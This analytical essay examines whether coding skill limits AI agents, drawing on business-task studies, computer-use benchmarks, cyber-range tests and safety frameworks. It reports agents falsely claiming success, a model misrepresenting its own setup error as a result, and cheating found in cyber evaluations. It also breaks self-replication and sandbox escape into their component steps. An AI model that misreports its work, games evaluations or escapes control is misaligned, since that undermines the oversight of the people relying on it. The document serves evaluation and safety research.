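Sometimes the agent failed to follow a rule. A leave policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent split them up. In some purchasing tasks, it correctly looked up the limits on margins and delivery times but then ignored them.

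Finally, the agent almost always reported success, whatever had gone wrong. Unlike the other failures, a false report doesn't cause a bad order, but it makes one more damaging because nobody knows to correct it.

### Why bad decisions go unnoticed

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the false reports to uneven feedback. If an agent misspells a field name or sends a badly formed request, it sees an error message and can try again. Odoo also rejects some obviously invalid entries. But it accepts valid entries that are wrong for the task, such as an order from a German vendor, a holiday in separate pieces, or a plan that costs $1,250 more than necessary. An agent that takes a run without errors as proof of success is usually right that its code worked, but it may have done the task wrong.

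They also suggest that training makes this worse. Coding agents learn from tasks judged by whether tests pass and code runs without errors, and they may apply that standard to work where code is only the means. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A person new to purchasing, with no such training, could also send a bad order and hear nothing back. Testing the effect of training would require comparing models with more and less coding training on the same scenarios.

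The account does fit the ServiceNow trials, in which failed and successful runs had similar rates of API errors. It also suggests a remedy in code. After placing the chair orders, an agent could run a short script that recalculates each margin and prints a warning if one is below 25%. Breaking the business rule would then produce an error message too. But an agent has to remember the rule to write the check, and the agent in Odoo sometimes forgot it. Training can improve this, and in the experiment with office tasks it made the model better at checking results and keeping track of requirements.

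Uneven feedback also affects which failures researchers find. A good coding agent fixes most of its broken requests during the run, so the mistakes left at the end tend to be ones that produced no error. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been worse at these repairs, the same 20 scenarios would have produced more coding failures. A list of an agent's final failures therefore shows what limits that agent, but it is little evidence of how much the agent relies on its coding skill.

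### Where coding was the limit

The same study also has evidence that coding skill can limit an agent. GPT-5's business plans were about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and sometimes better, but GPT-5 had more trouble making correct API calls and scored lower on all four measures. It resembles agent B in the invented payroll table, which knew the rules but failed mostly because it coded poorly. Ivanov and colleagues write that failures on complex tasks were "disconnected from raw coding ability", which describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 better than GPT-5.

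GPT-5 may have made some of its errors because it knew less about Odoo, though, not because it was a worse programmer, since neither model had full documentation for Odoo's API. Bechard and colleagues' agents sometimes did better with documentation and sometimes worse, so it is hard to guess how much it would have helped GPT-5.

A supporter of the skill claim could also argue that some of the planning failures were failures to use code. There are only 26 ways to divide 25 chairs in stock between two customers, and a short loop could calculate the cost and margin of each and pick the cheapest that complies. An agent that routinely wrote such programs would probably have found more of the best plans. But it would still need to give the loop the right deadlines, costs and rules. If it left out the margin rule, for example, the loop would pick the cheapest plan even if that plan broke the rule.

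### Coding error or knowledge error?

The vendor filter is the hardest of these failures to classify. The agent meant to select American vendors, but its program selected vendors with certain words in their names. A program that doesn't do what its author intends counts as a coding error here, and Ivanov and colleagues similarly describe the filter as a case of correct understanding but incorrect implementation.

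But the agent may not have known that Odoo records each vendor's country. In that case it lacked a fact about the system, and wrote the best filter it could from the names. Or it may have known about the field, or been able to find it with one query, and not bothered. Then it lacked care, since it already had the coding skill and a way to get the knowledge.

Two further trials would help to separate these explanations. A researcher could first ask the agent, in a new session, to write a script that selects vendors by country. If it can't, it lacks coding skill. If it can, the researcher could repeat the original task with an added sentence that identifies the country field. If the agent then filters correctly, it probably didn't know about the field before. If it still relies on vendors' names, it was careless.

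The classification matters because people settle arguments about what limits an agent by counting failures. Imagine 20 failed runs: 4 with broken API calls, 6 with shortcuts like the vendor filter, and 10 with forgotten rules or false beliefs. Coding caused half the failures if the shortcuts count as coding errors, and a fifth if they don't. Two careful people could therefore read the same logs and reach opposite views of the skill claim. Ivanov and colleagues don't count how often each of their four types occurred, so their study doesn't show which was most common.

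### Longer tasks and newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both old models now. Later models have been tested on OSWorld 2.0, the set of 108 long computer tasks mentioned earlier and described in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). In one task, an agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, works through an old-fashioned claims website, matches receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finds the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what it should do. Agents can click, write code, or do both.

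At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its average partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, was 54.8%. The two numbers differ so much because a task has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass them all to complete it. An agent that independently passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time would complete only 25% of its tasks, and at 98% it would complete 58%. Real checkpoints aren't independent, but a small gain in reliability can still greatly increase the number of tasks completed.

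XLANG Lab concluded from the agents' logs that basic clicking and coding were not the main problem. The agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than about 2.75 hours.

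Two models failed the same task for different reasons. The agent had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet while messages in a team chat changed the rules, the budget and the choice of vendor. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval in the chat. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, so it had more opportunities to make this kind of mistake. The mistake looks at least partly like a coding error, even though XLANG Lab's overall conclusion is that coding wasn't the problem.

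Other failures fit neither category. On a travel website, a pop-up kept moving around the screen. An agent would decide to click the close button, but the button would move before the agent clicked. The delay between looking and acting caused this, and neither travel expertise nor better programming in general would shorten it. However, an agent that thought to write a script to find the button in the page's code might avoid the problem.

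Scores have risen since the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores on the tasks that work without internet access, so they aren't comparable with the 20.6% of tasks completed at launch. The same announcement also gives results on two coding tests and on AutomationBench, which OpenAI groups with professional work:

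| Model | OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 18.1% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not given | 17.4% | 44.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 26.9% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 31.4% | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 41.4% | 57.9% | 74.1% |

Whether coding improved as much as computer use depends on the coding test. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the OSWorld 2.0 score rose by 6.9 points, while DeepSWE rose by 1.4 and Terminal-Bench by 20.6. Claude Fable 5.1 has the lowest DeepSWE score in the table but the second-highest on AutomationBench, which could count against the claim that coding skill limits agents. AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench put the five models in almost the same order, which could count for it. But terminal work also rewards persistence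 and checking, so that agreement fits the shared-ability view just as well.

Other comparisons also separate software engineering from the rest. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model 166 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the software engineering version, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. These differences are small. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields including law, finance and chip design. Yet Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering. If coding skill were the limit in all these fields, a model that was weak at software engineering would be unlikely to come first. But software engineering takes design and judgement as well as coding skill, so a low score there doesn't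 prove that the model can't write working programs.

### Models at work in a research group

Epoch AI has tested the leading models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

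The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models are not 65% of the way to doing the job, since Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement, which Mantell and Stewart say included designing informative experiments and interpreting results. When asked for a graphic in the house style, with many examples to follow, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while an Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple chart.

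In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Unlike the agent in Odoo, which had no sign that its orders were wrong, GPT-6 Astra had evidence of the problem in its results and misread it. More feedback would not have helped unless it had also checked why so many answers were missing.

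In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general index.

These results support the critics for the leading models, but partly because of which tasks were chosen. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, and models master well-defined coding tasks first, coding will account for a shrinking share of the remaining failures. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks in October, so coding may still be an important limit for them.

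### When another agent writes the code

In all the tests so far, the model writes its own code, so when it fails, it is hard to tell whether the idea or the code was at fault. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. In each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second agent, the same for every model, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The work stops after 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a powerful AI chip) or 120 hours of elapsed time.

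The score measures how efficiently a model uses computing time. A model that gets as far as a human expert in half the computing time scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3. On average, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The score is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

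Because every model had the same coding agent, differences in coding skill can't directly explain why some did better than others. Choosing experiments well and reading the results correctly made a substantial difference on their own. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't repeat the test with a better or worse coding agent, so we can't tell whether improving the code would have helped more than improving the choice of experiments. A model may also have become good at choosing experiments partly through training on code, since finding a bug often means testing a guess.

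The result also gives little support to critics who expect judgement to hold agents back for long. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Progress in the level of performance a model finally reaches has not sped up, and its doubling time is 14.6 months. But Claude Opus 5.5 has already beaten the experts at a skill on which Epoch AI found the leading models weak. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting findings. In TasteVal, the model receives a fixed problem and can use the results of each experiment to plan the next. At Epoch AI, a model often had to decide what was worth finding out, and it had only one attempt before a person judged the work.

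## What evidence would show that coding skill is the limit

TasteVal measured how much a better choice of experiments helps, but not how much better code helps, and testing the claim that coding skill is the limit requires both measurements. Researchers could test the claim in five ways: raise an agent's coding skill, lower it, hold it fixed while changing something else, hand part of the work to an expert, or check how well coding scores predict success at other tasks. Each test could produce a result that supports the claim, but something other than coding skill could also explain that result.

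### Raise coding skill alone

The most direct test is to improve an agent's coding skill, change nothing else, and measure its success at other work. If its success on a set of office tasks rises from 40% to 60%, while clearer rules, wider permissions and a better view of the screen each add less than 20 points, the result supports the claim that coding skill is the limit on those tasks.

It is hard to change an agent's coding skill without changing anything else. Training on code can also teach an agent to keep track of requirements and check its results, as training on office tasks did in Surge AI's experiment. An agent with those habits would do better at office work even if its code were no better. A researcher could check for this by including tasks that the agent does entirely by clicking, such as ordering a laptop through the web page. Coding skill doesn't help with those tasks, so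 if their scores also rise, the training improved something else as well. The researcher could also train a second copy of the model for just as long on tasks without code, to see how much extra training of any kind would have helped.

The test is cleaner when the training is narrow. Teaching a model the commands of an unfamiliar programming library improves its coding and probably little else, while training it to complete whole software projects could improve almost anything. The SkyRL-Agent experiment is among the closest to this test so far. It produced a large gain on software faults and very small gains on websites and research questions. But it did not also include improvements to the model's knowledge or access, so we can't tell what would have raised the website and research scores most.

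### Lower coding skill alone

A researcher could make the agent worse at coding by inserting faults into its scripts or making it use a language it knows poorly. If coding skill is the limit, the agent's success at other work should then fall sharply.

But success can also collapse after a loss of coding skill when coding is necessary but isn't the limit. For agent A in the invented payroll example, halving the coding score would halve success, from 0.38 to 0.19, although perfect coding would raise success by only 0.02.

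Small, equal cuts to each input are more informative. A small cut to agent A's knowledge would reduce its success almost twice as much as the same cut to its coding, so the comparison correctly identifies knowledge as the limit. The researcher also has to allow for the time an agent spends repairing the inserted faults, because it may run out of steps and score lower even if it could have completed every task with a few more.

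### Hold coding skill fixed and change something else

Researchers can also keep the same model and give it better documentation, more permissions, a larger budget or a different harness (the software that surrounds a model and carries out its actions). Coding skill is more likely to be the limit if none of these changes helps much, but if one helps a lot, something else was holding the model back.

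A test by the consultancy Booz Allen had the second result. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos broke into a live network, until a cheap harness closed the gap between the models. The harness didn't retrain any of them, so their own coding skill stayed the same. But a harness is a program, and it may have supplied code that the weaker models couldn't write. To interpret the result, a researcher would need to know whether the harness mainly provided working tools, a plan of attack, or a way to recover from mistakes.

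AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. More computing lets an agent plan and check its work for longer as well as debug for longer, so a better result with a higher cap would not by itself show that coding skill was the limit.

An experiment may find that nothing besides better coding skill helps an agent only because the other changes it tested were too weak. For example, a manual that leaves out the overtime rule won't help an agent that doesn't know the rule. Before concluding that knowledge doesn't matter, a researcher should try the manual on an agent that codes well but is known to lack the rule. If that agent doesn't improve either, the manual is inadequate.

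### Replace part of the work with an expert's

To compare two inputs directly, a researcher can divide each task into a plan and the code that carries it out. For a payroll, the plan states who should be paid, under which rules and by what date. Either the agent or a human expert can do each part, which gives four arrangements. The success rates in this table are invented:

| | Agent writes the code | Expert writes the code |
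|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the plan | 40% | 45% |
| Expert makes the plan | 75% | 80% |

Replacing the agent's plan with an expert's (moving down a column) adds 35 points, whoever writes the code. Replacing the agent's code with an expert's (moving across a row) adds only 5 points, whoever makes the plan, so planning is the limit. Even with experts doing both, 20% of the tasks fail, perhaps because of missing permissions or a customer who never replies, and better planning and coding would not fix those failures.

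In a second invented table, coding is the limit:

| | Agent writes the code | Expert writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the plan | 40% | 75% |
| Expert makes the plan | 45% | 80% |

Expert code now adds 35 points and an expert plan adds 5. The agent working alone scores 40% in both tables, so an assessor can't tell from that score which table describes the agent.

A researcher needs to test all four arrangements. Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, and every task it fails has both a bad plan and bad code. Supplying only an expert plan or only expert code would leave success at 40%, but supplying both would raise it to 80%. Someone who didn't test the two together would conclude that neither the plan nor the code mattered.

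The number of tasks matters too. With 100 separate tasks in each arrangement, the standard error of the difference between 40% and 45% is about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points but not one of 35.

The main confound is that an expert programmer may improve the agent's plan while coding it. If the plan pays overtime at the ordinary rate, an experienced payroll programmer may notice and correct it. The second table could then appear even though the agent's real problem was not knowing the overtime rule. To prevent this, the programmer has to carry out the plan as written and record any point where it is unclear. The opposite mistake is to give the agent an expert plan so detailed that it is nearly a program, such as one that says which column to multiply by 1.5 and in which rows. The agent would have little coding left to do, and the researcher would attribute to better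 planning an improvement that came partly from help with the code.

Planning and coding are also hard to separate when the agent learns about its task by running code, as the agent in Odoo did when it queried the database. The planner and the programmer then have to take turns, so that the planner sees the results of each program before deciding what to do next. TasteVal works this way, and adding a better and a worse programmer would make it a full replacement test.

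### Predict other success from coding scores

The last test uses only models' scores on coding, on other digital work, and on some measure of general ability, so it needs no new training or experts. Researchers would compare many models and check whether, among those with the same general score, coding scores still help predict scores on the other work, as they should if coding skill is the limit.

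The trouble is that no test measures general ability perfectly. Take the earlier example in which coding and office scores both reflect a shared ability *g*, and coding skill has no effect on office work. Now add a general test whose score is *g* plus an unrelated error with a variance of 1. Each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8. Among models with the same general score, the correlation between coding and office work is

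(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44

So the coding score still helps to predict office work because it is a second measurement of *g*, just as a second thermometer can improve an estimate of a room's temperature. But improving coding skill alone would not improve office work.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published scores for seven models from 2025 that allow a small version of this test. The models' coding scores on SWE-Bench Verified correlate at 0.74 with their scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at 0.88 with their scores on CVE-Bench, which uses web applications with known flaws. After adjusting for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the correlations are about 0.80 and 0.82. Coding scores therefore predicted hacking scores well, even after the adjustment. But seven models is a very small sample, and their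 MMLU-Pro scores all fall between 85.5% and 90.2%, so that test hardly distinguishes them.

The prediction also failed badly for one pair of models. Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 66.7% to 63.0%, but scored only 46.9% on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. An assessor who used the coding score to decide which model needed closer attention would have picked Claude Opus 4, even though GPT-5 did better on the hacking test.

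### Why the answer depends on tasks, access and date

Which skill limits an agent depends on its mix of tasks, so even a perfect experiment would not find a single limit on digital work in general. Suppose better coding would raise an agent's success rate on large spreadsheet jobs by 30 percentage points, better knowledge of company policy would raise its success rate on equipment orders by 10 points, and neither would help with the other kind of task. If 80% of the tasks are orders and the rest are spreadsheet jobs, better coding adds 6 points overall and better knowledge adds 8, so knowledge is the limit. If the same agent's tasks are split evenly, coding adds 15 points and knowledge adds 5, so coding is the limit.

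Access can change the answer in the same way. Coding may become the limit only once the agent's account has the permissions it needs.

The answer can also go out of date within months, because developers improve some inputs faster than others. In the payroll example, coding stops being the limit for agent B once its coding skill overtakes its knowledge and access. A useful finding therefore specifies the model, the tasks, the permissions, the computing budget and the month of the test. For example, a researcher can establish that coding skill was the main limit for a particular model on a particular set of 200 spreadsheet jobs in June.

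### Cyber capability

Hacking is a good place to look for evidence that coding skill limits what an agent can do, because an attacker has to read code closely and often has to write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Mistakes about cyber capability are also serious, since a company may use its tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and attributes the model's hacking ability to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). In an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working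 exploits.

This resembles the test of raising coding skill, except that reasoning and autonomy rose at the same time. Supporters of the skill claim can cite the first item on Anthropic's list, and those who believe in a shared ability can cite the other two. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI takes a similar view to Anthropic's, that attack ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming. Neither organisation says how much each area contributed.

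"Hacking" also covers several abilities that may improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported many more flaws, but the project that gave them access included up to $100 million in credits for running the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with heavy spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

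Even within exploit development, some stages are harder for models than others. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 known browser flaws that scores 16 steps between triggering a flaw and taking full control of the program. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. With the standard harness, only Mythos Preview gained full control, for 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model gained full control, and it did so twice, using a proprietary harness. The scores show at which step each model failed, but every step requires both programming and specialist knowledge, so they don't show which of the two the model lacked.

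### Coding up, hacking held back

Some developers have tried to improve coding without improving hacking. If they succeed, a coding score becomes a poor measure of the danger.

While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, reports a large coding gain, while thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* puts the model's cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6. Better coding may have pushed the cyber scores up while the other efforts pushed them down, so this doesn't prove that coding has no effect on hacking. But an assessor who expected the two to rise together would have overestimated the model's cyber ability.

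The Chinese company Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the effect. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber material both from the text the model learned from and from the environments it practised in, while trying to preserve its general coding skill. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

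| Model | Success on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The last two rows come close to holding coding skill fixed while changing domain knowledge. Removing the specialist material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But we can't attribute the whole increase to lost knowledge unless both versions code equally well, and the practice environments probably taught some programming along with the hacking.

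A supporter of the skill claim might prefer to compare the first and last rows, but that comparison doesn't isolate coding skill. The released model scored 47.7 points higher on the test than its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material, and that gain is five times the loss from the removals. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model also received substantially more reinforcement learning, spread across hundreds of kinds of task. This training could have made it more persistent or better at testing its guesses. Moonshot may also have missed some of the hacking material.

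Moonshot could separate these explanations by training two more versions of the model without the extra coding tasks but with all the other tasks. One version would include the hacking material and the other would not. If the extra coding tasks raised the hacking score far more than the hacking material did, that would support the claim that coding skill is the limit for this kind of work.

Comparisons between companies' models give mixed evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of the 58.2% that Moonshot lists for GPT-6 Astra, yet Moonshot says its model is behind the best closed models at hacking. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was also worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's output) may explain this. If so, Kimi K3 could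 have learned a lot of ordinary programming from other models' answers but very little about attacks.

Missing knowledge may also be easy to put back when anyone can download and retrain a model. AISI found that removing training data from open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect might not survive further training. An assessor should therefore treat the 81% as the released model's score, which a determined user might be able to raise by retraining it.

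### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models gained control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had first seen a model finish its simulation of a small, weakly defended network only that April, when Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts.

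Nobody relying on DeepSWE would have expected the jump from never to always, because GPT-6 Astra was barely ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol there, although it was well ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the GDPx evaluation described as bad at software engineering, attacked more efficiently than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

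The models had a goal and no further guidance. AISI, as quoted by Zorz, says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned across systems, and "built or repaired their own tools". Building tools takes coding skill, but choosing a good experiment is closer to what TasteVal measures. Since the models did all of this in the same runs, the result doesn't show which ability GPT-5.6 Sol lacked.

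A replacement test could help show whether coding skill is the limit. In some runs, a security expert could choose the next step while the older model wrote the tools. In others, the older model could choose while a stronger model wrote them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so results for a person working with a model are still missing.

The test's conditions also limit how much its results show about real attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Cheating can also distort such tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check what an agent did as well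 as whether it succeeded.

### Self-replication

Self-replication is an agent's ability to copy itself to another computer and keep running there. In 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a benchmark for detecting early signs of this ability. Scores for the models of that time are a poor guide to current ones, but self-replication illustrates why assessors should test the parts of a dangerous task separately.

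To copy itself, an agent would need a computer to run on, a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a working installation, and a way to keep running. Coding skill matters for the installation and for keeping it running. It matters much less for getting the computer if the rental company requires payment and proof of identity. If the developer has published the weights, the agent can download them. Otherwise, getting them depends on how well the developer guards them.

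Suppose an agent's chances of managing these parts are as follows. The figures are invented, and each chance is independent of the others:

| | Computer | Weights | Installation | Staying running | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.065 |
| With perfect installation and upkeep | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| With a person who rents the computer | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.648 |

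Better coding raises the agent's chance of succeeding alone from 6.5% to 8%, while one accomplice raises it to 65%. An assessor would underestimate the danger from misuse by considering only the agent's chance when acting alone, and would overestimate that chance by considering only its skill with installations. The agent would also have a reason to look for flaws that let it take over a computer instead of renting one. If it were good enough at that, coding and hacking skill would also raise its chance of succeeding alone.

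AISI has since added a more specific test, SandboxEscapeBench (March 2026), which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers run them. A sandboxed agent might need to do this before it could copy itself anywhere.

### Coding tests in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which capabilities would make them strengthen their safeguards or delay a release. These thresholds can describe a dangerous result. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets "given only a high level desired goal". The definition does not include coding scores. In 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that its early test results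 were strong enough that it could not rule out this level.

Autonomy is harder to test by its results, because few companies want to leave a model alone for a month to see what it does. Engineering tasks are a convenient substitute, since a program can often check the answer. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the tasks it used to test AI research ability included writing kernels (small programs that run on AI chips), training a language model, and building a new kind of compiler. Anthropic also surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and tested cyber capability separately.

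Such a substitute can be sound even if the skill claim is false. A doctor can use a high temperature to spot an infection without thinking the temperature caused it. If coding and autonomy depend on a shared ability, a rising coding score is a good reason to look more closely at a model. Suppose five of a company's 20 models are dangerous, and eleven models score above 60% on coding, including all five dangerous ones. If the company uses that score to decide which models to test further, it will do some extra testing on six safe models but won't miss any dangerous ones.

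This works only while coding scores track the dangerous capability. A developer who trains hard for the coding test can raise the score without making the model more autonomous, as happened to some extent with SkyRL-Agent's browsing results. Removing hacking material can also make a model less dangerous without lowering its score, as partly happened with Claude Opus 4.7. Companies therefore need to recheck the relationship for each generation of models by testing the dangerous capability directly.

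A low coding score is a weaker reason to call a model safe. It would be enough if the dangerous task required the agent to write difficult programs that nobody else could supply. But Booz Allen's weaker models caught up once they had a better harness, and a criminal could give an agent ready-made tools.

Testing a model on engineering tasks makes the most sense when the worry is that AI will take over AI research. Much of that research is programming, so a model that trains a language model in a test is doing part of the actual work. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and a company that tests only programming could fail to notice that a model has become good at both.
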